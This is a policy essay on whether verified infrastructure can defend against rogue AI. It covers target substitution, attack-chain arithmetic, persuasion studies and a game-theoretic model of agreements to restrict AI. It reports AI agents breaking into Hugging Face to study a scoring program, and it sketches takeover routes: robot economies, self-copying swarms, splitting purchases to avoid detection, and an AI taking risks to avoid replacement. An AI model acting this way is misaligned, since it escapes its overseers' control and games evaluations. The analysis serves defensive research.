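In a hypothetical example, a country has five targets, and successful attacks on them would do 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 units of damage respectively. The government can make a target completely safe, and it starts with the one where an attack would do the most damage.

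| Targets protected | Average damage from a random failure | Damage from the best attack left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If failures occur at random and equally often across the targets, protecting three of them removes 27 of the 40 units of damage, or 67.5 per cent. But an attacker who can choose will move to the most damaging unprotected target, so the damage from the worst attack falls only from 10 units to 7.

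This counts against Ammann's hope that many narrow applications will add up to broad protection. If an attacker can choose the target, each of the first four protections reduces the damage from the worst possible attack by one unit, and the last reduces it by six. The order also matters, because if the government protects the targets worth 9, 8 and 7 but not the one worth 10, the worst attack is still just as bad.

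The fall from 10 to 7 could still be very valuable. If the country can recover from 7 units of damage but not from 8, protecting three targets has ruled out catastrophe, which is the aim of the defensive argument. Opponents then have to name an attack that would still cause 8 or more units of damage. The obvious candidate is an engineered pandemic, which a verified power grid would not prevent.

Many attackers also don't look for the most damaging target. Criminals want money, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to understand a scoring program. If half of all incidents hit targets at random and half come from someone who maximises damage, protecting the three biggest targets lowers the average damage by 47 per cent, from 9 to 4.8.

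Changing targets can also take a lot of effort. A team that has spent a year learning how one electricity company's equipment works can't use most of that knowledge to attack a port. AI probably reduces that effort, because one model can be trained on the manuals for both.

The government might do better to spread its money. Suppose every £1m removes one unit of damage from any target. Making the three biggest targets completely safe costs £27m. Spread across all five, the same sum could bring each down to 2.6 units. Random failures would do the same average damage under either plan, but the most damaging attack would do 2.6 units instead of 7.

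Real costs are less regular, but the first improvements at any site, such as changing a factory password, tend to be the cheapest, which strengthens the case for spreading the money. Proofs suit this strategy if many sites can share them. A verified firewall that works in front of thousands of different plants therefore fits it better than a verified controller that protects only one kind of plant.

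### Attackers who move within a network

Target substitution also happens inside a single system. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, modelled it as a contest with three moves. A defender chooses what to protect, an attacker who can see the protection chooses what to destroy, and the operator then runs whatever is left at the lowest cost. The defender therefore has to solve

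min over w, max over x, min over y of cost(y),

where w is the set of protected parts, x is the set of attacked parts and y is how the operator runs the system.

They applied this to a test grid with 69 power lines. The attacker could destroy four lines, the defender could protect eight, and every megawatt-hour of unmet demand cost $1,000. With no protection, the most damaging attack cost $915,023 an hour.

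The best plan for protecting eight lines reduces the damage to $421,028 an hour, which is 46 per cent of the original damage. It protects only two of the four lines in that attack. The attacker leaves the other two alone, presumably because they matter less once other parts of the network are secure. Protecting all four, and choosing the other four lines to protect as well as possible, works less well because the attacker moves to different lines and still causes $538,192 of damage an hour.

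Some systems are easier to protect. In a model of the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, an attacker could stop all the oil by destroying two storage sites. When the defender secured a ten-mile zone around each site, three-quarters of the capacity survived any number of attacks elsewhere. Protecting these two sites works well because all the oil starts from them. A company with money for only one or two verified controllers should look for bottlenecks like these.

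Brown and colleagues warn that if a company removes every spare route from its supply chain, any broken link will cut somebody off. An AI planner that saves money this way could make deliveries easier to attack, even if its software is perfectly secure. Keeping a few alternative routes may cost little.

"Defending Critical Infrastructure" (2006) concludes that "the attacker has the advantage", because the defender must protect a huge, scattered set of targets and the attacker needs only a few. The paper's model gives the attacker perfect knowledge of the system. This was a cautious assumption in 2006, but it may be more realistic for an AI that can read everything a utility has published. In the paper's exercises with teams of military officers, public sources often supplied all the information needed to plan a devastating attack.

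Hiding some defences makes it harder for attackers to avoid them. In a model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, visible patrols and sensors raised the chance of detecting an infiltrator only from 4 to 11 per cent, because the infiltrator could take them into account when choosing a route. Hidden sensors and surprise roadblocks raised it to 60 per cent, although infiltrators would eventually learn about them. ARIA's teams have to publish their proofs, but utilities can keep some of the benefit of secrecy by not saying which sites have the verified product.

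*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) also considers defences that protect every site at once, such as border security and intelligence. In the five-target example, a measure that made every attack 30 per cent less likely to succeed would lower the attacker's best expected result from 10 to 7, as much as making the three biggest targets completely safe. Preventing the theft of powerful AI models and quickly detecting agents that escape from their tests would both be measures of this kind.

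Powell's framework also covers threats that are partly deliberate and partly not. Storms and intruders threaten the same power lines, so a grid company may be able to justify a better controller by its protection against storms alone, even if every intruder would switch to another target.

### When a plan needs every step

Target substitution matters much less if the attacker has to complete every step in a series. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of success. The whole plan then succeeds 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If a defender cuts the chance of one step to 10 per cent, the plan succeeds less than 7 per cent of the time. In that case, protecting one domain well greatly reduces the total danger.

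Protecting a domain blocks a step in an attack only if the attacker has no other way to complete that step. If there are three independent ways, each 90 per cent likely to work, closing one lowers the chance of completing the step from 99.9 to 99 per cent. An AI that needs electricity might steal it, buy it or generate it, so keeping intruders out of the grid prevents only the theft.

An AI's chance of success also depends on how many times it can try. If a plan has a 6.6 per cent chance of success, an AI that can try it 20 times has about a 74 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if each failure has a 50 per cent chance of alerting people who then stop the attempts for good, the overall chance falls to about 12 per cent. Detecting failed attempts can therefore be as important as making each attempt less likely to succeed.

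Brown and colleagues model a government as the attacker, trying to delay another country's nuclear weapons programme. The model identifies which embargoes, sanctions or military strikes would delay it most. They say the model applies to any complex industrial project that a competitor can delay. An AI that had to build its own factories and robots would have such a project. Disruption might only delay that project, but delay is most of what Ammann hopes for.

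### What the published scenarios require

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Taking away any one of them would stop it from doing so. He adds that some of the five are enough by themselves for an AI to survive locally.

He also notes that the most extreme scenarios often rely on technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as genetic engineering. One example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings, AI systems win the trust of political leaders, build a large robot economy with their approval, and only then kill humanity with engineered pathogens. A verified power grid would not block any of these steps, because the robot factories have permission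 to use the electricity.

The malware, the swarm and the slow loss of control in the table come from Gruetzemacher.

| Scenario | What it requires | What verified infrastructure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of essential services | Any one weak target | Protect the targets that have it |
| Malware released by a rogue agent | Any computers with the right flaws | Protect the computers that have it |
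| Swarm of AI agents that copy themselves | Enough poorly secured computers anywhere | Little, unless most computers have it |
| Engineered pathogen | Every step from design to release | Help to enforce screening of DNA orders |
| Takeover through a robot economy | Trust, factories, robots and power | Help people to keep control of an off switch |
| Slow loss of control | Growing dependence on AI, without an attack | Nothing, and it could increase the dependence |

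Verified controllers help most against sabotage, but that is also where an attacker can most easily switch to another target. Blocking one step would achieve the most against a takeover plan, but verified controllers help much less there because they mostly protect systems that such a plan does not need to attack.

The slow loss of control is a particular problem for this proposal. Gruetzemacher describes how, without any attack, organisations gradually come to depend on AI, people lose the skills to manage without it, and supervision weakens. A company that hands its plant to an AI controller because it comes with a proof could become part of this process, even if the proof is correct.

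### Persuasion

An attacker who can persuade an engineer to open a valve does not need to break into the controller. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A comparison group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

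| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the debaters every advantage they could think of. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching then let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

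The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups that made more factual claims persuaded more people, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

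In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations.

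This is good evidence that AI can outargue experts in a paid online chat between strangers. It is weaker evidence about dangerous persuasion, because donating less than £1 is a much smaller concession than handing over a password. A campaign to change a country's politics would also have to reach people repeatedly, but an attacker who only needs an official to approve one request does not need a lasting effect.

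AI persuasion may benefit people who already have power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could influence a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models. Proving that a water pump's controller is safe does not protect against this.

The test with the restricted AI suggests a partial defence. Someone who controls the channel can limit how much an AI writes, which may make it no more persuasive than a human expert. Ammann proposes an extreme version, in which the AI can give only one provably correct answer or none. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* noted that an AI might still send signals through how long it takes to answer. Neither limit applies to an AI outside the defender's control.

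### Money, AI research and a separate base

Money can buy many of the things that an attacker would otherwise have to steal. An AI with enough money could rent computers, pay people to do physical work and fund political campaigns. Verified banking software would carry out these payments, just as a verified firewall passes on any command from a genuine account.

People can also stop infrastructure without hacking it. Brown and colleagues consider the 2002 labour dispute that closed ports on the American west coast at least as damaging as the 2001 anthrax attacks that closed postal services in the east. An AI that could provoke such a dispute could close ports without attacking their cranes.

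AI research is another route, because a system that improves AI can do so in its developer's own data centre, using electricity the developer has paid for. Ammann limits her approach to AI that could help rogue actors cause large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. If AI speeds up its own development, it may pass that upper limit sooner. Models based on known physics might then leave out things an attacker can do. A secure grid gives people more time to deal with sabotage, but it does not delay the point at which AI passes that limit.

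An AI might also build its own infrastructure in a remote place, underground or even in space, using machines that make more machines. It would then need nothing from the public grid. The early stages would be the easiest to interrupt, because the first robots, chips and generators have to come from existing factories, and somebody has to sell and transport them. Officials could watch for suspicious purchases, but an AI could split its orders among many companies, and legitimate AI developers buy the same equipment in large quantities. An AI would also need to buy fewer robots as ordinary robots become more capable.

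### Limits that apply to any intelligence

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American research organisation, apply the methods of security engineering to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They propose building defences on mathematical and physical limits, which hold however intelligent the attacker is.

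They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, and an AI called AIvan that wants to read a message between them. They give Alice and Bob stronger defences as they assume greater powers for AIvan. Alice and Bob keep their keys offline, shield their equipment so that it does not leak radio signals, adopt encryption that should resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

A one-time pad is a random key, as long as the message, that is used only once. Suppose the message is YES or NAY, and the key shifts each letter along the alphabet by a random amount. An eavesdropper who sees QXB can find one key that turns it into YES and another, equally likely, that turns it into NAY. A more intelligent eavesdropper does no better, because the intercepted letters carry no information about which of the two keys the sender used.

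Vermeer and Heitzenrater want "defenses that buy time" by making attacks more expensive and more likely to attract attention. They do not promise perfect protection, and they present the feasibility of their approach as a hypothesis for others to test. The approach resembles the five-step example, in which detecting failures cut the attacker's chance of success from 74 to 12 per cent.

The people who hold the keys remain a weak point because an AI could persuade them to authorise a sensitive action. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion often fails and may expose the attacker, and they suggest requiring several people to authorise such actions. If an AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each of three officials, and the chances are independent, it has a 0.8 per cent chance of persuading all three. If any three of five officials can give approval, its chance of getting approval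 rises to about 6 per cent. If one fake emergency would fool everybody, the chances are not independent and requiring more approvals adds little protection.

A larger difficulty is that a one-time pad protects only messages, and a society has much more to protect. Barriers weaker than a one-time pad have often failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control system had no internet connection. The attackers found a way round an imperfect barrier without having to overcome a law of physics. A superintelligence could do the same, so a few perfect safeguards are of limited use if it can avoid them.

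### Keeping an off switch

Gruetzemacher builds on the RAND work but asks what people could do after they have lost control of an AI. He distinguishes scenarios in which people could regain control only through extreme sacrifices from those in which they could not regain it at all, and he wants to move as many as possible out of the second group. For example, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation. Power stations could have physical switches that let people shut them down quickly whatever the software does.

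This gives defenders a different goal from keeping the power on. If nobody can disrupt the grid, it will also keep supplying a data centre that is out of anyone's control. A controller whose specification requires only continuous supply might try to reconnect a data centre that the authorities are trying to cut off. The specification therefore needs an exception for authorised shutdowns, which intruders like those who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 would try to exploit. Physical switches at each site would make the exception harder to exploit remotely.

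A working off switch offers no protection if nobody is willing to use it. Gruetzemacher warns that a widespread emergency shutdown could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He argues that leaders would be more willing to order one if society could survive the consequences, and he names food supplies as an early priority.

Verified controllers could make a shutdown of the national grid less dangerous, for example by helping a water company keep pumping with its own generators. Making a shutdown easier to survive may be the best answer to target substitution, because it helps whatever the AI was attacking.

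Gruetzemacher also hopes to deter AI systems from attempting a takeover by making them less certain of success. But he acknowledges that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway.

His plan requires a list of every assumption that must hold for people to regain control. He accepts that compiling it would take many experts and might never end. As with the list of biological threats, nobody could show that it was complete. He leaves out how people would detect the loss of control. He also warns that many of the measures would achieve little unless countries adopted them worldwide.

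### Defending many domains at once

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a much broader programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including "defensive" and "decentralised". He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers in four areas: large-scale physical defence, protection against disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge what is true.

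In the five-target example, this is like spreading the £27m across all five targets. It also covers persuasion, which verified controllers do not. But progress is unlikely to be equal in all four areas. Engineers can prove that a firewall rejects a forged message, whereas nobody has a comparable guarantee that a tool will protect voters from manipulation. An attacker who can choose would therefore concentrate where defences are weakest.

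Buterin is one of the best-known advocates of broad defence, but he also supports being able to slow AI itself. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare. This would slow the AI directly, whatever it was attacking. So he accepts part of the critics' case, that defence may not be enough if AI itself remains unrestricted.

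## Whether hardening helps or hinders an agreement to restrict AI

A country that restricted AI on its own, as Buterin's proposal might require, could lose its lead to a rival that did not. An agreement between rivals would avoid this. Hardening could make such an agreement easier to reach, because a country with good defences has less to fear from a rival that cheats. But hardening could also make governments feel safe enough to do without an agreement.

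The Safeguarded AI programme began with the hope that rival powers would agree to use advanced AI only with guarantees. In Dalrymple's 2024 plan, they would lift the restriction within 15 years, once systems with guarantees could defend society against rogue AI. ARIA has since judged such an agreement less likely, but its model of the powers' choice still helps to show how hardening affects their incentives.

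### ARIA's two-player model

In an appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), two players race to develop advanced AI, and each decides whether to restrict itself to AI with guarantees. A catastrophic accident is worth 0 to both players. Winning the race with unrestricted AI, without an accident, is worth 1. The other assumptions are:

- Unrestricted AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing an accident, and restricted AI a 0.6 per cent chance.
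- Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. A player who restricts alone wins only 5 per cent of the time.
- A player who loses to unrestricted AI keeps 10 per cent of what the winner gets. A player who loses to restricted AI keeps 99 per cent, because ARIA assumes that the winner would share the benefits.
- The restriction lasts ten years, and during that time AI yields 16.9 per cent of what it would otherwise yield.

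ARIA discounts future benefits by 5.33 per cent a year, the Federal Reserve's interest rate at the time. At that rate, 59 per cent of AI's total value comes after the restriction ends, and the players keep all of it. They also keep 16.9 per cent of the remaining 41 per cent, so restricted AI is worth about 66 per cent of the total.

A player who defects, by refusing to restrict while the rival does, has a 95 per cent chance of winning and then a 50 per cent chance of avoiding an accident. That contributes 0.475. The small chance that the restricted rival wins and shares the benefits adds 0.03. ARIA works out the other payoffs in the same way:

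| | Rival restricts | Rival does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Player restricts | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player does not restrict | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone. A player does better to restrict if its rival restricts (0.66 against 0.51), and not to restrict if its rival doesn't (0.28 against 0.08). Both players restricting and neither restricting are therefore Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player would gain by changing only its own choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player does better to defect whatever its rival does, so both defect even though both would prefer to cooperate.

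A Stag Hunt still requires trust. Restricting gains a player 0.15 if the rival restricts, and costs 0.20 if it does not. A player should therefore restrict only if it is at least 57 per cent confident that the rival will. (This figure and the variations below are new arithmetic with ARIA's formulas, not results that ARIA published.)

Dalrymple believed that governments did not yet see the choice this way. He estimated that they expected restriction to last 30 years and restricted AI to yield 3 per cent of its unconstrained value. On those figures, mutual restriction is worth 0.23, less than the 0.28 from an open race, so neither player wants an agreement. He hoped a successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, which is just enough to make the choice a Stag Hunt.

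The length of the restriction matters much more than the returns during it. Even if AI yielded nothing for ten years, restricting together would have a payoff of 0.59, and defecting alone only 0.50. But with a restriction of 15 years and returns of 5 per cent, the limits in Dalrymple's plan, defecting alone has a slightly higher payoff. At those returns, the restriction has to end within about 14 years for restricting together to be the better choice.

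### If hardening makes unrestricted AI less dangerous

Let p be the chance that unrestricted AI causes an accident. With ARIA's other assumptions unchanged, defecting alone yields about 0.95(1 − p) + 0.03, restricting alone yields 0.095(1 − p) + 0.03, and an open race yields 0.55(1 − p). Restricting together yields 0.66 whatever the value of p.

| p | Defecting alone | Restricting alone | Neither restricts | Type of game | Confidence in the rival needed to restrict |
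|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.44 | Prisoner's Dilemma | No level is enough |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.33 | Stag Hunt | 82% |
| 50% (ARIA's value) | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Stag Hunt | 57% |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.17 | Stag Hunt | 23% |
| 95% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | No Conflict | None |

The kind of game changes at a p of about 34 per cent and again at about 93 per cent. A player who defects gives up an almost certain 0.66 for a gamble worth 1 if it succeeds, so defecting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 66 per cent, which means a p below about 34 per cent. When p is above about 93 per cent, unrestricted AI is so dangerous that each player would restrict it whatever the rival did. A graph in the appendix shows the same three kinds of game in the same order, although ARIA drew it for a different discount rate.

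Hardening could lower p, at least for accidents that cause harm through infrastructure. Suppose it lowers p from 50 to 20 per cent, and nobody can enforce an agreement. If the players would have raced anyway, each player's payoff rises from 0.28 to 0.44. If they would have restricted AI together but now race, it falls from 0.66 to 0.44. On average, hardening leaves them better off only if the chance of an agreement without it was below about 43 per cent.

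A smaller improvement could do more harm. If p falls only to 30 per cent, the agreement still breaks down, but an open race yields just 0.39. Hardening then helps on average only if the chance of an agreement was below about 29 per cent.

These calculations leave out two ways hardening can support an agreement. First, it can shorten the agreement, because in Dalrymple's plan the restriction ends when the defences are ready. If better tools cut the restriction from ten years to five, the payoff from restricting together is 0.80, and the game remains a Stag Hunt until p falls to about 20 per cent.

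Hardening can also help by protecting a player whose rival cheats. If good defences let the loser of the race keep 30 per cent of the winner's value instead of 10 per cent, each player needs to be only 50 per cent confident that the other will comply, rather than 57 per cent. The 34 per cent threshold stays the same because it depends only on what a player can gain while its rival is restricting AI.

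A government acts on its own estimate of p, which may be too low if it overestimates its new defences. If two governments believe that p has fallen to 20 per cent when it is still 50 per cent, they will race expecting a payoff of 0.44 when the true expected payoff is 0.28. A verified power grid could encourage this mistake, because people can easily repeat "proven safe" without the assumptions behind the proof. Governments can reduce the risk of this mistake by having experts estimate how much each defence lowers the total danger, including the danger from attacks that the defence does not address.

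### How far to trust the model

The model's central figure, a 50 per cent chance of an accident, is an assumption rather than an estimate. ARIA calls it "minimally confident", meaning that it commits the modeller as little as possible to either outcome. This is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows the answer, but it puts the game on the Stag Hunt side of the threshold without evidence that the real risk is that high. ARIA gives no derivation for the 0.6 per cent figure.

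The discount rate matters as much. At 1 per cent a year, the rate ARIA used for its graph, a ten-year delay reduces value only slightly, so restricting together is worth about 0.91 and the threshold falls from 34 to about 9 per cent. A patient government could therefore keep to an agreement that an impatient one would break at the same level of risk.

The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which the threshold depends only on how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. For an agreement to hold, p must exceed 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. ARIA's figures give a ratio of about two, since a defector risks 0.66 to gain 0.34.

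The essay treats nine as a conservative ratio because catastrophe probably means extinction. It notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so an agreement could hold by their own figures. But a commenter pointed out that a leader might value winning very highly if advanced AI could save them from dying of old age. Such a leader's ratio could be far below nine.

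ARIA's assumption that a restricted winner would share the benefits almost equally may be the hardest to believe. If the loser kept only half as much as the winner, restricting together and defecting alone would have almost the same payoff. If the loser kept less than about 49 per cent as much, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma even at a p of 50 per cent. An agreement would therefore need credible terms for sharing what restricted AI produces.

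Real races also have more than two players. Suppose there are five, and a single defector spoils the agreement for everyone else. If the players decide independently, each has to be about 87 per cent confident in each rival to be 57 per cent confident that all four will restrict. Open-weight models add many players who would never take part in the negotiations.

The model covers accidents but not attacks by criminals or other outsiders. It therefore leaves out one of the best reasons for hardening, which is that criminals will not obey a treaty. Even if governments restrict new AI systems, people can misuse the ones already available, and water companies will need protection from that misuse.

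It also allows for only one accident, caused by the winner. If each player's unrestricted AI could cause a catastrophe independently, an open race would be worth only 0.14 when p is 50 per cent. Each player would then need to be only 28 per cent confident that the other would restrict in order to do the same. The 34 per cent threshold would not change, because there is still only one unrestricted AI when one player defects alone.

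### Safety measures that let the danger grow

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue more generally, in *AI Safety* (2025), that safety measures can backfire. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

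1. A safety failure is certain. One of their definitions is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of that failure.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to decide which premise is false.

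Hardening resembles the chalk only if it encourages people to build more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues exempt measures such as locking a front door, because a lock does not help anyone become a more capable burglar. They also accept ordinary efforts to limit damage, unless these speed up the development of powerful AI. A float that stops a water tank from overflowing does not make AI more capable, but such defences could still do harm indirectly if governments took them as a reason to relax restrictions on AI.

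Hardening could still be worthwhile even if it leads governments to allow more powerful AI. Suppose that without hardening, AI would first fail at a power level of 10, and that the damage equals the power. Hardening halves the damage at any given level, but governments respond by letting AI become more powerful before it fails. If it reaches level 15, the damage is 7.5, so hardening has helped. If it reaches level 25, the damage is 12.5, and hardening has made things worse. If damage rises faster than power, hardening has to reduce it by more to compensate for the same increase in power.

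Cappelen and colleagues doubt that defences can keep up. They argue that every safeguard relies on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, whereas an attacker can do damage almost at random. Both are strong objections to defences that must recognise each new threat, such as DNA screening, but weaker ones to physical limits such as a pipe's capacity, which more capable software does not increase.

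The philosophers also suggest that handles fixed to the cliff might help even a climber who is bound to fall. The handles would let her climb higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall. Verified infrastructure could help in the same way if it prevents more damage when something fails than it causes by encouraging people to take risks.

Critics can reject the first premise. Suppose that without safety measures a failure is certain and does 10 units of damage. With them, there is a 30 per cent chance of avoiding failure for good, but a failure would do 13 units of damage. The measures then reduce the expected damage from 10 units to 9.1. Cappelen and colleagues reply that for this objection to hold, safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, which they think is unlikely.

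Another reply is that minimising the size of the first failure is the wrong goal. The philosophers discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though this makes the first attack much larger. They answer that the case of AI is less clear, because a small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, and because AI that seems safe may attract more funding and bring the larger disaster sooner. But they concede that the overall effect needs careful study. It would also be hard to justify to a town that it must go without clean water so that others can learn from the experience.

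In an online discussion, one reader objected that the paper had overlooked the main safety measure many people propose, which is to stop building more powerful AI. A pause does not help the climber get higher. The paper's argument therefore supports restricting AI, and it counts against hardening only if hardening replaces restriction. A government can do both, as Buterin recommends.

The argument is stronger for verified AI controllers than for verified firewalls, because a method for training reliable controllers would let companies use powerful AI in places where they cannot yet trust it, which a firewall would not do. Dalrymple raised a related concern in 2024, warning that ARIA's machine-learning research could greatly help people who wanted to misuse AI, because a method that makes AI follow any specification would also make it follow a harmful one. He therefore planned to keep the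 research secret, but ARIA later cancelled the grant for it.

### Proofs that rivals can check

Proofs can support an agreement more directly, by showing each side that the other is keeping to it. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that rivals who do not trust one another could still check each other's proofs. One of her examples is a proof that a data centre used no more than an agreed amount of computing to train a model.

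Some of these could be zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A country could show that a training run had stayed within the limit without handing over the model or its data. Ammann contrasts this with assurances based on testing, which are hard for a rival to trust unless the developer also shares commercial and strategic secrets.

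In ARIA's model, at a p of 20 per cent, defecting secretly has a payoff of 0.79 and keeping to the agreement has a payoff of 0.66. If inspectors caught a defector early enough for the rival to join the race on equal terms, both would get 0.44. Defecting would then stop being worthwhile once the chance of being caught that early exceeded about 39 per cent. Even fairly unreliable inspections could therefore offset the way hardening weakens the incentive to comply.

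A proof about a declared data centre does not rule out a secret one. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden sites, for example by tracking chip sales or unusual electricity demand. They would have to find them quickly, because a defector caught only after winning the race has lost nothing.

The country checking a proof also needs to know that the proof describes the machine in use. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication for this, but it is harder to arrange between rival powers than between a company and its customer, because each side may suspect the other's chips. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann still lists this among the open problems. She writes that methods for protecting privacy and securing supply chains exist but need more work before they suit proofs of this kind.

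ARIA can help with this even though it no longer relies on an international consensus. Dalrymple wanted the programme's basic tools to be open source partly so that countries could check one another's AI systems against agreed rules. Ammann has kept them open by default. A rival government is more likely to accept a proof if its own experts can inspect the program that checks it.

Governments could also write hardening into the agreement by listing the defences that must be in place before they lift the restriction. Each new defence would then bring the end of the restriction closer, but no government could use it as a reason to leave early.
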